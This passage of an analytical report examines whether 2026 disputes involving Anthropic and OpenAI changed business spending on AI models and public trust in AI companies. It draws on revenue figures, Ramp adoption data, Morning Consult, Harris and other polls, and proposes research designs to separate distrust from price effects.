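The companies' revenue includes sales to the large customers that Ramp misses. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*). Anthropic's increase of $5.4 billion was smaller than its $6.8 billion increase the quarter before, but larger than OpenAI's increase of about $3.3 billion.

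Business customers accounted for most of OpenAI's revenue growth. Their spending doubled in the third quarter and made up about half of revenue, so it must have risen from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the growth to demand for OpenAI's recent models and enterprise products. Some of that money may have come from companies that would otherwise have spent more on Claude. But Anthropic's revenue also grew, even allowing for the two companies' different ways of counting sales through cloud partners, so its customers as a group did not leave.

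A quarterly total is an imprecise measure of how many customers left over a dispute that peaked at the end of July, because those who left then had already paid for a month of the quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 凤凰网. That is roughly $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion over the quarter, so OpenAI's sales rose considerably during it. The figure does not show whether the extra money came from Anthropic's customers.

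Revenue also depends on a few customers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. If that 1% halved their spending on Claude, Anthropic would lose 40% of its business revenue without losing a single business customer. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's prospectus shows that two customers provided almost a quarter of its 2025 revenue. One large customer's purchasing decision could therefore look like a widespread loss of trust, and many small customers could leave without a noticeable drop in revenue.

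### Distrust, price, performance and a second supplier

The motives for switching should leave different patterns in the data:

| Motive | Expected pattern | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Anthropic | Companies stop paying it, even for rivals that cost as much | The share paying Anthropic rose after July, but more slowly |
| Distrust of all closed labs | Companies replace both labs with open models, even without a saving | Almost all platform users still paid a closed lab in June |
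| Price | Companies move work to cheaper models, including the same lab's | Cheaper models took much of the growth in use |
| Performance | Spending follows new models | Sol overtook Fable within weeks |
| Wish for a second supplier | Companies add one and keep the first | At least half of paying businesses paid both labs |

Price is the best-supported explanation, partly because companies worried about it before the summer disputes. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reported that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude with more value for customers. Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reported that the effective price companies paid per token fell 41% from March to September. Kharazian's November update found another 21% fall in the following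 month's data. When prices fall by 21%, a company can use about 28% more tokens and spend only 1% more. Spending can therefore stay flat even if customers rely on a supplier more than before.

The effect of the July dispute is especially hard to separate from the effect of price, because OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% in the same week as Valdarrama's protest. The cuts came within three days of the release of Kimi K3's weights. A developer who moved from Claude to OpenAI in August may have disliked Anthropic's lobbying, wanted the lower prices, or both.

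Distrust is more likely to drive customers away when switching is easy, and analysts disagree about how easy it is. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, called switching costs between Claude and OpenAI's Codex minimal. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54% of business spending on AI coding and expects switching costs to protect it. Both could be right if a developer can easily try Codex on the next task but a large company needs months to remove Claude Code from its testing and compliance systems. In that case, distrust would first affect where developers send new work, and the number of paying companies would change later.

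Some companies also have strategic reasons to leave that imply no complaint about Anthropic's behaviour. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, October 2026) reported that both companies, which make their own AI products, wanted to depend less on other firms' AI. A company that had trouble when Fable was withdrawn might likewise want a second supplier but blame the government rather than Anthropic.

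Political anger seems to have had little effect on business purchases. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which the public closely associates with the Trump administration, had the largest gain in Ramp's October figures, rising from about 4.1% of businesses to 6.3%. Kharazian saw no evidence that its ties to Trump would reduce business demand. Some customers may have refused to buy from Musk, but far more companies started buying.

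### Data that could identify the cause

Monthly records of each company's token use and spending by supplier would show whether customers left, cut back or only sent new work elsewhere. To isolate the effect of distrust, a researcher could compare companies that faced the same prices but different disputes. For example, design-software startups had more reason than hospitals to fear competition from a product like Claude Design. If both groups had been increasing their use of Claude at the same rate before April, and only the startups then cut back, fear of competition would be a likely cause.

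Anthropic's retention rule may have forced some companies to avoid Fable even if they trusted Anthropic completely, because they had promised their own clients not to store their data. Those companies could return once Anthropic dropped the rule in September, while companies that had lost confidence in Anthropic had less reason to. Anthropic's gain of 1.1 points in October is consistent with some of the companies with client promises returning, but falling prices could also explain it. Distinguishing the legal problem from lost trust requires knowing which companies had zero-retention agreements before June.

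A survey experiment could separate developers' motives more directly than asking why they left. Researchers could offer each developer a choice between two models of equal price and ability, and randomly vary what they reveal about the makers' conduct. If 50% chose Claude without that information and 42% chose it after reading about Fable's hidden limit, learning about the limit would have reduced Claude's share by 8 percentage points. Repeating the question with a 20% discount on Claude would show how much of that loss the discount would recover.

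## What opinion polls show about trust in AI companies

Most people don't pay AI companies, so sales figures don't reflect their opinions. In polls from late 2025 and 2026, few Americans said they trusted AI companies or their leaders. Trust in the best-known AI brands had begun to fall by the end of 2025, before the Pentagon dispute. Many people had no opinion of Anthropic.

### Trust in AI, in the companies and in their leaders

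Several polls that commentators cite on trust in AI companies asked about something slightly different. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey on how people feel about the technology. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covered businesses that use AI, most of which don't build it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presented Morning Consult surveys on the technology, the companies and their leaders. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that CNBC, a business news channel, asked young adults about nine named executives. The claim that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology comes from a YouGov survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company.

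| Subject | What the poll asked | Who and when | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Whether its growing use makes people more concerned or more excited | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited | McClain and Park |
| AI | How much they trust it | 1,048 US adults, 6 May 2026 | 36% not at all, 27% a little | Laughlin |
| Businesses | Whether they trust them to use AI responsibly | US adults, 2026 | 27% "a lot" or "some" | Gallup |
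| AI companies | Whether they trust them to decide how AI is developed and used | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November–11 December 2025 | 15% do | Anthropic |
| AI companies | Whether they trust them to use AI responsibly | Same as Laughlin's above | "No" ahead of "yes" by 14 points | Laughlin |
| Leaders | Whether they are "generally credible and trustworthy" | Same as Laughlin's above | 12% agree | Laughlin |
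| Leaders | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | More than 1,000 Americans aged 18–34, published August 2026 | 35% trust the most trusted; 81% do not trust the least trusted | Wilkins |

AI companies came last in Anthropic's survey at 15%, behind state and local government (19%), the federal government and international bodies (20% each) and independent experts (43%). These shares add up to 117%, so people could evidently choose more than one. The other 85% include people who skipped the question or didn't know, so they do not all necessarily distrust AI companies. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, although the result supports the outside oversight it was campaigning for. The survey ended before any of the 2026 disputes.

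Low trust in AI companies' leaders may also partly reflect indifference. Only 12% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that the leaders were credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

CNBC's poll seems to have left less room for undecided answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did best, with 35% trusting him and about 65% not, so almost nobody was undecided. Many respondents had probably never heard of some of the nine executives, and "don't trust" is a natural answer about a stranger. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put distrust of both Amodei and Altman at about 75%, whereas Wilkins gave 69% for Altman. By either count, Amodei had no advantage over Altman among young adults less than six months after the Pentagon dispute.

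Small differences in question wording can matter. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question dated 13 November, was about the leaders of "major AI companies" as a group. Someone might think these leaders are honest in general but not trust them to act responsibly on AI, which is what CNBC asked about.

People trust particular AI brands more than the industry. Morning Consult also asks whether people trust each brand to do the right thing, and calculates net trust by subtracting the share who distrust it from the share who trust it. In April 2026, net trust averaged 8.5 points across ten AI brands. ChatGPT scored 18 in the United States, about twice OpenAI's score, so some people trust the product more than its maker or don't know who makes it.

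Opinion in Britain is similar. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. In October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five were not fans of the big AI companies. But net trust in ChatGPT in Britain rose by 4.6 points in the year to April.

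### How the Axios Harris ranking works

The Axios Harris Poll 100 compares the reputations of individual companies. In May 2026, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios.

Axios (2026) described how the polling firm Harris builds the ranking. In December 2025 it asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions made the list, so a company can qualify by being widely disliked. A second sample of 18,523 people then rated companies on seven dimensions of reputation, which include the direction of the business as well as trust and character. Each person rated three companies they knew "very" or "somewhat" well, and each company's score comes from about 325 people.

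The familiarity rule matters more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters on 13–20 March, just after the Pentagon dispute. Of these, 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% had heard of Anthropic. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school. Harris weights its raters to resemble the adult population, but this doesn't add the opinions of people who don't know the company.

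Morning Consult asks everyone, which makes the two companies look much more alike. These are its figures for March and April 2026, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |

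Harris asks people who have an opinion of the company, and Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI only among those people. Anthropic's high rank is good evidence that people who know the company tend to think well of it, but it does not show that the public trusts Anthropic more than OpenAI.

Ranks also make small differences in score look large. In 2024, Microsoft ranked fifty places above OpenAI (18th and 68th) but scored less than six points higher (77.5 and 71.8), according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). If the 2026 scores are about as close together, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also around six points.

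### The partisan gap at OpenAI

OpenAI held the same rank in 2024 and 2026, but Republicans went from scoring it 1 point higher than Democrats did to scoring it 12 points higher. The average gap between the parties among the ten highest-rated companies was only 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

Chance probably does not explain the change, even with so few raters. If 130 people from each party rated OpenAI each year, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 5 points for each year's gap and 7 points for the change between them, which is less than the observed 11 points. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's 1-point gap is indistinguishable from zero.

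In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' average net trust in the ten AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The partisan gap also widened at Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, so Brockman's donations and the Pentagon contract probably don't fully explain it. Trump's embrace of the industry may have reassured Republicans and put off Democrats, whatever any one company did.

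Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute was not the main reason for its good result in the Harris ranking. Harris collected its ratings from 13 February to 3 March, and Trump's ban and OpenAI's contract came on 27 February. If the ratings arrived evenly, about three-quarters of them came before either event. The ranking also can't show whether Anthropic's standing had changed, because 2026 was the company's first year in it (The Washington Times, 2026).

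### Whether trust fell after a dispute

Pollsters can measure a change in trust only by repeating the same question. YouGov (2026) found in mid-February that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, and Morning Consult found in May that 63% trusted it only a little or not at all. These polls used different questions and samples, so the five-point difference does not show that trust fell after the Pentagon dispute.

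Morning Consult's brand tracking is the best repeated measure. Average net trust in the ten brands peaked at 12.1 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin linked the start of the decline to news in late 2025 about chatbots' effects on mental health, privacy incidents, deepfakes and layoffs that companies attributed to AI. The decline began before the later disputes, which may have added to it.

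The results for individual companies show no clear effect either. Over the year to April 2026, Anthropic gained 1.4 points and OpenAI lost 2.2. These changes are consistent with the Pentagon dispute helping Anthropic and hurting OpenAI, but both are within the margin of error. Morning Consult surveys 700 to 5,000 people a month about each brand, and even with 5,000 in both months, the margin would be about 2 points for Anthropic's change and 3 for OpenAI's. Perplexity, which had no part in the dispute, lost 5.4 points.

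Even a large boycott could barely affect such a poll. If all 4.5 million people QuitGPT claimed were American adults who had gone from trusting OpenAI to distrusting it, they would be about 1.7% of the adult population, and OpenAI's net trust would fall by 3.3 points. On the same assumptions, the organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations would mean a fall of about 0.15 points. The lack of a visible drop is good evidence against a mass change of opinion, but weak evidence about whether a few million customers are angry.

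Later polls measure trust in companies less precisely. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. Among political groups, it fell most for Republicans (from 41% to 35%), who had kept their trust in AI brands. Because Gallup asks the question once a year, the results cannot show which month's news mattered.

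Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. The first ran from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July, after the dispute over Fable 5's hidden limit. The share who expected AI to have a bad effect on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither survey included questions about AI companies, so the results can only show that the disputes did not noticeably worsen opinions of AI itself.

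Many respondents probably knew too little about these events to react to them. Just before the ban, most people in another Morning Consult survey had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute, and three weeks later about half of registered voters had not heard of Anthropic. The published results of the repeated polls do not separate people who knew about a dispute from those who didn't. Comparing how the two groups' answers changed would be a much better test of a dispute's effect on trust than the national average.

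### Jobs, data centres and general pessimism

Growing fear of job losses fits the timing of the decline in trust better than any one dispute does. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup's figure for a similar question rose from 73% to 79% in one year, and Pew's rose from 64% to 71% in two years. Executives at AI companies have predicted heavy job losses, so people may distrust the companies because they fear for jobs.

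Data centres are a weaker explanation. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, but people did not become more negative about AI's effect on the country. Energy costs are part of the opposition to data centres. In the first survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 26% were unsure.

People also care about how AI companies behave. When Morning Consult offered a list of criticisms of the companies, 39% of respondents agreed that people had used their products to spread misinformation and 38% that the products threatened jobs. Almost as many agreed that the companies dismiss legitimate concerns (33%), misuse personal data (33%) or put profit before the public good (31%). In YouGov interviews conducted by an AI system, 32% of respondents discussed corporate responsibility. Someone may both fear for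 her job and think the companies are playing down the danger, and it is hard to separate the two in a poll.

Some young people's distrust may have little to do with AI. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 and found that 48% called the economy poor and 66% disapproved of Trump. "They're kind of thumbs-down on everything," said Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm Generation Lab ran the poll. Yet 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. In *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, Stewart and Tanner (2026) see the AI backlash as the continuation of a decade-long decline in young people's trust in technology firms.

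Opinion moved in opposite directions at different ages, so general pessimism cannot explain everything. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The national figure stayed at 50–52% throughout, which hides both changes.

The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) cites an NBC News poll taken after the Pentagon dispute, in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A single poll taken afterwards doesn't show that the dispute changed anyone's mind, and the article also cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of respondents already distrusted AI.

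Comparisons between countries suggest that much of the cause of falling trust is local. ChatGPT's net trust rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Morning Consult reported a yearly change, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's conduct was the same everywhere, but people abroad may have heard less about it, so the disputes may still have contributed to the decline.

### Whether distrust spreads between companies

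Trent argues that the public holds one firm's failure against every AI company. If so, the companies' ratings should fall together. Seven of Morning Consult's ten brands lost net trust over the year, but a shared worry, such as jobs, would produce the same pattern. Google's Gemini also gained 6 points while its competitors were in the news, so any damage from their failures was too weak to stop its rise.

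People distinguish AI companies from the rest of the technology industry. The research firm GlobeScan asked nearly 32,000 people how well different sectors fulfil their responsibilities to society, according to Trellis' *AI companies face uneven public perceptions*. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reported that technology companies ranked near the top in Britain and the United States, and AI companies much lower. These rankings do not show whether people also distinguish between individual AI companies.

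DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes closest to a direct test, but its trust question named only ChatGPT as an example, so it cannot show whether facts about Altman also lowered trust in Claude or Gemini. Researchers could test this more cleanly by telling a random half of participants about OpenAI's conduct and then asking everyone about Google and Anthropic. Any spillover would probably be largest among people who know little about the individual companies, which in Anthropic's case is most of the public.
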